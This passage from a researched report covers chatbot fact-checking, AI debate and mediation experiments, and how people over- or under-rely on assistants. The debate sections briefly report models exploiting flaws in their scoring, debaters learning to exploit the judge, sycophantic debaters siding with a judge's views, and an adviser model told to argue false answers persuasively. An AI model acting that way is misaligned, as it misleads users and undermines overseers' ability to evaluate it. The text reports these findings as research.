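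Results also depend on the questions asked. NewsGuard picks claims because they are false and spreading, while the BBC's stories are well reported and easy to find. Most questions probably fall between these two kinds, and Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers some of them. For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day, and they analysed the answers to 22 of those questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods around the sensitive topics. The most common problems were that chatbots gave outdated facts or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

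Results have also improved. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study in February 2025 to 37% in the EBU study, according to ASIS International. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, when several of the assistants it tested were running on newer models.

### Compared with no check at all

Audits compare chatbots with a perfect answer, but an X user who doubts a post rarely has one. Without the chatbot, the user would usually guess. In Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% of the questioned posts never received a note, displayed or not. Professional fact-checkers miss about half of even the prominent election rumours.

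How accurate Grok has to be to improve on a guess depends on how far the user trusts it. With about half of questioned posts true, a sensible user who doesn't ask would be 50% sure. If the user asks Grok and then has confidence *c* in its verdict, their Brier score will improve on average if Grok is right more often than

(*c* + 0.5) / 2.

Grok needs to be right 62.5% of the time for someone who ends up 75% confident, and 75% of the time for someone who believes it completely.

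Grok is probably above the 75% threshold on ordinary written claims, though the evidence is indirect. About 80% of Grok's clear verdicts match Perplexity's, and the best chatbots correctly answer about 80% of questions about the day's news without multiple-choice options. Grok could easily fall below 75% on a dramatic video from a war zone, and a trusting user would then be better off staying unsure. An assistant that flagged its guesses would lower the risk, because the user would have less confidence in those answers.

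Without a chatbot, some people would check a claim with a search engine rather than guess. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and far more people see them.

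The comparison is less favourable to Grok if it replaces Community Notes. Grok gave about thirty answers for every questioned post that displayed a note. Thirty replies with the median audience of 44 would get about 1,300 views, although a few popular replies get far more. A note on a widely shared post can reach hundreds of thousands of people, including those who never doubted the post. If volunteers stop writing and rating notes because anyone can ask Grok, people who don't ask will lose the corrections that notes provide. AI-written notes avoid this problem as long as enough people still rate them.

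## Whether debate and mediation tools help people judge

Someone who asks Grok about a post gets one answer and has to decide whether to believe it. If a second AI system argued against that answer, the user would also see what might be wrong with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems with greater knowledge than their own. Mediation tools are meant instead to help people who disagree find a statement they can all accept.

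### How an opponent can help a weaker judge

In the debate game, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Because only one can win, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about counting prime numbers, and the same method works for polling stations. Debater A says that ten of a town's twenty stations have closed, and debater B says that only two have. The judge has no time to check all twenty, so B asks A how many have closed among the ten north of the river and the ten south of it. A says five in each area. The true figure is one in each, so B challenges the northern figure and asks A to split that area again. If A's total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong too, so B always has something to challenge.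 After at most five splits, they disagree about a single station, which A says has closed and B says is open. The judge phones that station and finds that it is open.

The judge has checked one station instead of twenty. Twenty splits would be enough for a list of a million items. A has to keep a false story consistent through every question, while B only has to find one false step.

Irving and colleagues make this precise with an idealised judge, a computer program that can do only a manageable amount of work on each question. Alone, the judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one adviser proposes solutions for it to check, it can also solve those in NP. With two perfect debaters, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE problems include working out who would win a long board game if both sides played perfectly.

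The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and only experiments can show where that is true. The last step of a debate has to be something the judge can check, so two systems can't usefully debate a coin toss that nobody sees. A dishonest debater might also make an argument so tangled that the judge can't evaluate it. Judges may reject a sound rebuttal because it contradicts what they already think.

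Irving and colleagues mainly wanted to use debate in training. A model that had learned to win debates by being honest could then answer questions without the public having to read a debate. Their rules let both debaters give the same answer, or argue that a question is too hard to settle. Most later experiments instead assign one debater to each side, so one of them always has to argue for something false.

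### Early experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved people's accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues held longer debates in which the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, and judges did better than with a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the mistakes people made with a human consultant to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

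Khan and colleagues (2024) had similar success with language models as the debaters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that people judging those debates were right up to 88% of the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tried subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question alone. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters finding the right passage for the judge.

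Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps if no information is hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critique raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just noting them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate with less computation.

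### When people already have opinions

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people with strong views. They recruited 34 people in the United States with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge scientific claims, such as whether surgical masks block aerosols better than homemade ones. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and answered the participant's questions. In the other half, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

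| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs. Its lead over the single adviser was larger in the mainstream group because the adviser made that group less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not statistically significant.

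Participants' confidence was also better calibrated after a debate (Brier score 0.231) than after hearing from a single adviser (0.335). Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the debate score and much better than the single-adviser score.

The comparison is unfair to ordinary assistants, because the researchers made their single adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Their detailed results imply that people ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave people better informed than a debate would (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% ≈ 70%). Today's assistants are probably right more often than that on ordinary written claims. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser is unreliable or has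 a reason to mislead.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. The researchers collected judgements from 507 people across five set-ups. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had only funded research and then lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. One debater pointed out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976, while the other claimed that there had been no working supersonic airliner to ban.

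Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. Accuracy among the 80 people who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The groups were small. The p-value for debate was 0.028, meaning that if debate made no difference, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The debate group also started below chance, so it had more room to improve. It finished 9 points ahead of the single-adviser group, with a margin of error of about 15 points. When another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic, they were right 58.4% of the time, a rate the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing.

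Combining several people's judgements helped. After the experiment, the researchers sorted judges into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%, again with a p-value of 0.028. Voting helps partly because some individual mistakes cancel out. Three independent judges who were each right 57.6% of the time would produce a correct majority 61% of the time. When people discussed a debate with each other, however, their accuracy stayed at about 62% while their confidence rose.

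Weaker AI judges gained little from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that wasn't statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debaters. Newer models may judge better. The result matters for training because people don't have time to judge every debate, so developers would need AI to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training through debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

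### From experiments to public life

Debate is a natural way to counter misleading selections of true facts, because an opponent can bring up the facts an assistant left out. But an opponent can also create doubt about something settled. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 35% of people who began with the wrong answer corrected it after the debate, and 11% of those who began with the right answer abandoned it. If those rates held for every question, debate would improve accuracy only where fewer than about 77% of people already knew the answer. On a question that 95% get right, accuracy would fall to 87%. The mainstream participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment changed their answers at similar rates, which would put the threshold at 76%. People may be less likely to abandon an answer that nearly everyone knows, but these experiments didn't test that.

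Irving and colleagues' original rules would reduce this risk, since both debaters could say that the Earth is round. But in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models tended to choose the side that matched the judge's apparent views over the one that matched their own earlier answers, so two sycophantic debaters might both agree with the user. Encouragingly, models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, but their arguments against it received higher ratings for clarity and relevance. When debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage, so a fair debate needs to control for order.

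Participants in the experiments also made an unusual effort. The researchers paid them, and Carro and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes each, which few people would spend on one social media post. Editors, fact-checkers and the adjudicators that Evans and colleagues proposed are more likely to read full debates. For everyone else, a short critique below an assistant's answer may be more practical.

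Many public questions don't have two opposing answers. An economist might say that a small rise in the minimum wage eliminates few jobs and a large one eliminates many, but if one debater must argue that a rise destroys jobs and the other that it doesn't, neither has a reason to say so. The debate rules also suit proofs better than conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. One false step invalidates a proof, so Irving and colleagues let a debater win by refuting a single point. For uncertain evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point and lose only if they overstate it. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

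### The Habermas Machine

The best-known mediation tool is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

The researchers put people in the United Kingdom into groups of about five and asked them questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The software used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts. Participants then ranked the leading statements and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used those criticisms to produce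 revised statements for another vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training who could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how well the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

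The process also brought people's opinions closer together. Agreement, measured as the share of a group on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side, rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can move this measure by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to roughly one such change in five discussions. Agreement didn't rise in groups that only read each other's opinions. However, views converged similarly when the human mediator had written the preferred statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to AI.

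The machine's statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Minorities averaged 29% of a group, and their opinions had a 29% weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's own views still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

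### Agreement and accuracy

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If five residents had all read the mistaken article about their polling stations, they might unanimously endorse a statement calling on the council to reopen all ten. By the experiment's measures, this would be a complete success. The rise in support for a smaller prison population also doesn't show whether participants learned anything about prisons. Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, but this one did not.

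In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original design set this issue aside. They suggest giving participants an AI assistant that draws on balanced, vetted information, or letting them challenge each other's factual claims through a system like Community Notes. Either addition might help the mediator improve accuracy as well as agreement. Researchers could test this by asking participants factual questions before and after the discussion.

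A statement meant to please a thousand people may have little substance, and nobody can easily check that it reflects what people wrote. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, producing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. Residents could read their own table's statement and see what happened to it at each later stage. AI critics, or even a debate, could help check the statements.

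*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the simulated election infers people's preferences among the drafts instead of asking for them. If the model misreads people who write less fluently or use non-standard English, it effectively miscounts their votes. Participants rank the finalists themselves, but they never see the drafts that lost the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions so they can correct them.

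Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe, who notes that Habermas didn't want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. In The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Clay Shirky of New York University warns that AI tools for groups may hide disagreements, because companies profit from telling groups what they want to hear. Tessler and colleagues had already replied to part of this in 2024, arguing that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without sharing every view in it.

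Developers could also instruct such a system to point out disagreements, which would often help a group find the truth more than a compromise would. If the system reported that three residents think ten stations have closed and two others think only two have, the group would know exactly what to look up.

Mediation takes participants' time as well. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but it is open to Lazar and Manuali's objection that people would lose a chance to change their minds.

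## Whether people can tell when to trust an assistant

Most people who ask an assistant a question get a single answer, with no opponent to criticise it. They can rely on the assistant too much, by accepting a wrong answer (overreliance), or too little, by rejecting a right one. Telling people to be more sceptical leads them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. If she accepts every answer, her accuracy is 90%. If she can't tell which answers are wrong, but accepts only 80% of them and uses her own judgement for the rest, her accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, which is six percentage points lower.

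Another user accepts 95% of the assistant's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. When the assistant is right, he ends up right 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 98% of the time. When it is wrong, he ends up right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. His overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 36%, or about 92%, slightly better than the 90% he would get by accepting everything.

This assumes that the user's answer is independent of the assistant's, but the two often get the same questions wrong. If the second user correctly answered only 30% of the questions the assistant gets wrong, and still averaged 60% overall, he would score about 90% and gain almost nothing from his good judgement.

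*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, so following all of an accurate system's advice doesn't count. Some experiments use measures that blur this distinction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, so people would have scored 75% for appropriate reliance by following all its advice. More detailed advice and explanations raised the actual rate from 61.8% to 66.9%, but because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting bad advice.

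### How people and AI do together

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a language model's answer to each. Half of the model's answers were wrong. People who saw no information about the model's uncertainty accepted about 82% of its right answers and about half of its wrong ones. They were right 66% of the time, well above the 50% they would have got by accepting every answer.

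If the assistant were better, and right 90% of the time, people who accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before would score only about 79%, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. Judging each answer would beat accepting them all only if the assistant were right less than about 74% of the time.

Experiments in many fields fit this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied widely between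 experiments. However, the researchers' conventional analysis in 2024, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in that earlier analysis, people and AI working together beat the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case where people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People would have scored the same by accepting 78% of the AI's answers at random and otherwise keeping their own. As models improve, they will be the stronger partner on more tasks, so people's corrections will more often make the result worse.

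People can do much better under good conditions. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates and made a final choice. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, higher than the 77.6% a team would have got by always picking the better of its two AI answers.

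The players rarely relied on the AI too much or too little. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and missed a right AI answer in 3.9%. The main exception was when one AI teammate shared the team's mistake. Teams then failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

On other questions, an AI teammate could answer without asking, and the team had to decide whether to silence it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing it, but 73% of these decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had lost points for the team.

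These players had several advantages over ordinary users. They knew the subject, committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and saw how often each AI was right. The organisers also chose questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses. During the tournament, the teams got better at choosing the right answer when their two AI teammates disagreed, improving from 27% to 75%. The study was observational, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered most, but an experiment from November 2026 suggests that feedback is important.

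### Learning from an assistant's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to trust a good assistant more than a bad one. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size would be smoother. Students averaged about 49%, no better than guessing.

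Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others didn't. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often it persuaded participants.

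| Adviser's record | Unsure of own answer, feedback | Unsure of own answer, no feedback | Sure and right, feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the good adviser much more often than the bad one. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference (38% versus 48%). Even with feedback, 61% of the people who were unsure sided with an adviser they had just seen get four questions wrong, though they also rated it as unreliable.

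The 67% is the most worrying figure for anyone who hopes to build a reliable assistant, because finding out that the adviser was reliable made people easier to mislead the one time it was wrong. These participants had answered the last question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, before the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Of those who knew that the adviser had been right all four times before, 67% changed their minds, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback.

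People had some ability to tell true arguments from false ones. Across all four experiments, people who were 90% sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument against it than a false one. Among people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point, so those who use assistants because they don't know the answer are the least protected from false arguments. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant to persuasion, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

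In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The AI persuaded participants 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers often didn't know the subject, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people trust AI more. But a good track record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans.

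The first three experiments used students at one American university, and none of the four paid people for accuracy. The conversations were short. The researchers had also told the model to persuade people of its assigned answer even if it was false, whereas an honest assistant would often have admitted that the participant was right.

The experiments probably also gave people better feedback than they get in ordinary life. A voter who believes a false report about a closed polling station may learn the truth only after the election, and someone who asks whether a pension reform will work may never find out.

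### Remedies and their costs

Designers can't usually tell users the right answer, so they have tried other ways to help people judge.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. This may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains from AI in experiments where it explained itself. If an AI is usually right, following it more will improve people's results, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes.

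Citations helped more in the same experiment, where people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if it came with sources. But people open few of them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which ChatGPT's users clicked on about 12% of its references, the highest rate for any assistant tested, and most people were satisfied anyway. A better approach is to cite evidence that people can check without leaving the page. The trivia players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited particular clues from the question.

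An assistant can also state how sure it is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Meta, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one of several chatbot answers, some with a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. The confidence labels changed people's opinions only slightly. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though one wrong answer recommended a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone would have acted on the answers.

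Interviews with eight users suggest that one reason is confusion about what stated confidence means. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar problem in people's behaviour when they tested three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. None made people more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step cut the rate at which people clicked on links from 56% to 32%, perhaps because the display felt like a substitute for checking. However, the researchers deliberately used ordinary uncertainty estimates, which are often overconfident, so well-calibrated ones might work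 better.

How an assistant expresses uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more right answers.

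Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own view first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such prompts can reduce overreliance. But answering them takes effort, and people can tire of them. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that the prompts sometimes make people defer to a machine even more, and that doctors who get too many alerts start to ignore them.

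One experiment with 400 people doing logic puzzles and estimation tasks compared three remedies for overreliance: a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected good advice. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), highlighting uncertain words and only implying the answer also often took people more time.

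Such a remedy can backfire, as the earlier example shows. Suppose a warning lowers the share of wrong answers that the second user accepts from 40% to 20%, but also lowers the share of right answers he accepts from 95% to 80%. His overall accuracy falls from about 92% to 88%, so he would do better to accept every answer. The same warning could be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose.

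An assistant could also decline to answer when it isn't sure, which OpenAI's researchers want benchmarks to encourage. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to this in a series of personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because they found the advice less tiring to evaluate. Others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound and the AI withheld it at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether abstention protects people from errors.

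### Whether people lose skills

Someone can rely on an assistant sensibly every day and still become worse at working without it. Experiments on reliance rarely measure this, since most last less than an hour.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and found that those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on people's own accounts and can't show what caused what. People may also sensibly think less about tasks that AI does well.

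Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) summarises the result as lower brain engagement and less critical evaluation among those who used a language model. But people who put less effort into a task with help may still be able to do it without help. The researchers did have some participants swap conditions in a later session, but only 18 people took part.

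Tests of what people can do afterwards are more informative. In the arithmetic and reading experiments mentioned earlier, people did worse after losing access to AI. There is also some evidence from professionals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the decline. If AI did cause it, it weakened a skill the doctors already had.

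Students are supposed to be building skills, so trials of AI tutors are a more direct test, and two large ones from 2026 found opposite results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, published in June, Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a typical year's progress and would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most. In October, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that, based on sections of the same course taught by 30 instructors at a US university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

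The trials differed in students, subjects, countries and measures of success, so they can't show why the results conflict. One plausible reason is that teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while the university students could use a tutor as they liked.

An earlier experiment supports the idea that the kind of help matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students an ordinary chatbot, a tutor designed to give hints instead of answers, or neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on an exam taken without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided this harm. A student or teacher who saw only the practice scores would not have known that the ordinary chatbot had harmed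 learning.

### Whether a more honest assistant would help

As an assistant becomes more accurate, people come to expect fewer mistakes. This is one way that better answers could weaken the incentive to think, as Hila argues. Jones and colleagues' experiments support part of this worry, since people who had seen an adviser get everything right were easier to mislead.

Most users would still believe fewer falsehoods with a more accurate assistant. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and a user accepts 40% of its errors, he believes four wrong answers in every hundred. If the error rate falls to 2%, he believes at most two, even if he stops checking. If it falls only to 5%, he believes more wrong answers than before only if he accepts more than 80% of the errors. A user can therefore be worse off if a modest improvement makes him far less careful, or if the few remaining errors are unusually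 harmful.

An assistant that says when it is unsure shows people where to expect mistakes, which accuracy alone does not do. Suppose an assistant is right 90 times out of 100 and says it is unsure about 20 of its answers, including eight of the ten wrong ones. If a user replaces those 20 answers with her own guesses, which are right 60% of the time, she gets 12 right, the same number as the assistant. But if she looks them up and gets 18 right, her total rises from 90 to 96, and she has to check only a fifth of the answers.

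An assistant's stated uncertainty is therefore most useful for choosing what to check. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees used it to decide "how much research I should put in myself". This fails if people treat high confidence as proof that somebody has checked the answer, or if the stated uncertainty doesn't match where the assistant makes mistakes. When the trivia players and their AI teammates disagreed, the AI's confidence scores were barely better than chance at showing who was right. Models do better on some calibration tests, but users most need reliable confidence scores when they disagree with the AI.

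Since feedback helped people most, assistants could also show how often their past answers were right. Separate figures for different subjects would be more useful than a single overall figure, such as 95%, which would mostly encourage people to accept everything. A voter who learned that an assistant was right 97% of the time about voting rules but only 60% of the time about local news from the past day would know to call the council before believing that ten polling stations had closed.

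## What follows when a few companies supply most answers

If an assistant gives a whole town the same wrong answer and only one voter calls the council to check, she protects only herself, and everyone else believes the mistake. Researchers use the term "correlated errors" for mistakes that many people or systems make together because they share a source. How common these errors become depends on how people divide their questions among assistants and how similar those assistants are.

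### How people divide their questions

In October 2026, ChatGPT received 56.6% of worldwide web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. ChatGPT's share in the United States was 62.9%. The worldwide market is still concentrated, but less than in February 2025, when ChatGPT had 76.5% of visits. Two visits picked at random would have gone to the same chatbot about 60% of the time then, compared with about 40% in October 2026.

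These shares leave out phone apps, assistants inside other products (such as Meta AI), and popular Chinese chatbots (such as Doubao). Including them can change the shares a lot. In January 2026 Grok had 3.5% of web visits but, by another firm's estimate, 15.2% of the app market (Fortune, 2026). Political questions may be more concentrated than other questions. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, based on a marketing company's panel of users, puts ChatGPT's share of prompts about the US parties and the midterms at 70% to 85%.

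Google reaches more people than Gemini's share suggests. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*). More than a billion people have used AI Mode, which turns a search into a conversation (Battelle, 2026, *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*). AI Mode still handled only 6.8% of all searches in October data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports that 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google. Few people therefore depend on one company alone, but many now get both their first answer and their second opinion from OpenAI and Google.

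People can also avoid the big providers by using an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run a copy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months. The true gap may be wider, because developers can tune models to well-known tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

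### When copying a good assistant makes a group worse

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between a right answer and a wrong one, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority of a large enough group is then almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time.

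Suppose 101 residents vote on whether ten polling stations have closed. The table shows how often the majority would be right, depending on how the residents formed their opinions.

| Where the voters get their answers | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Their own independent judgement | 60% | 98% |
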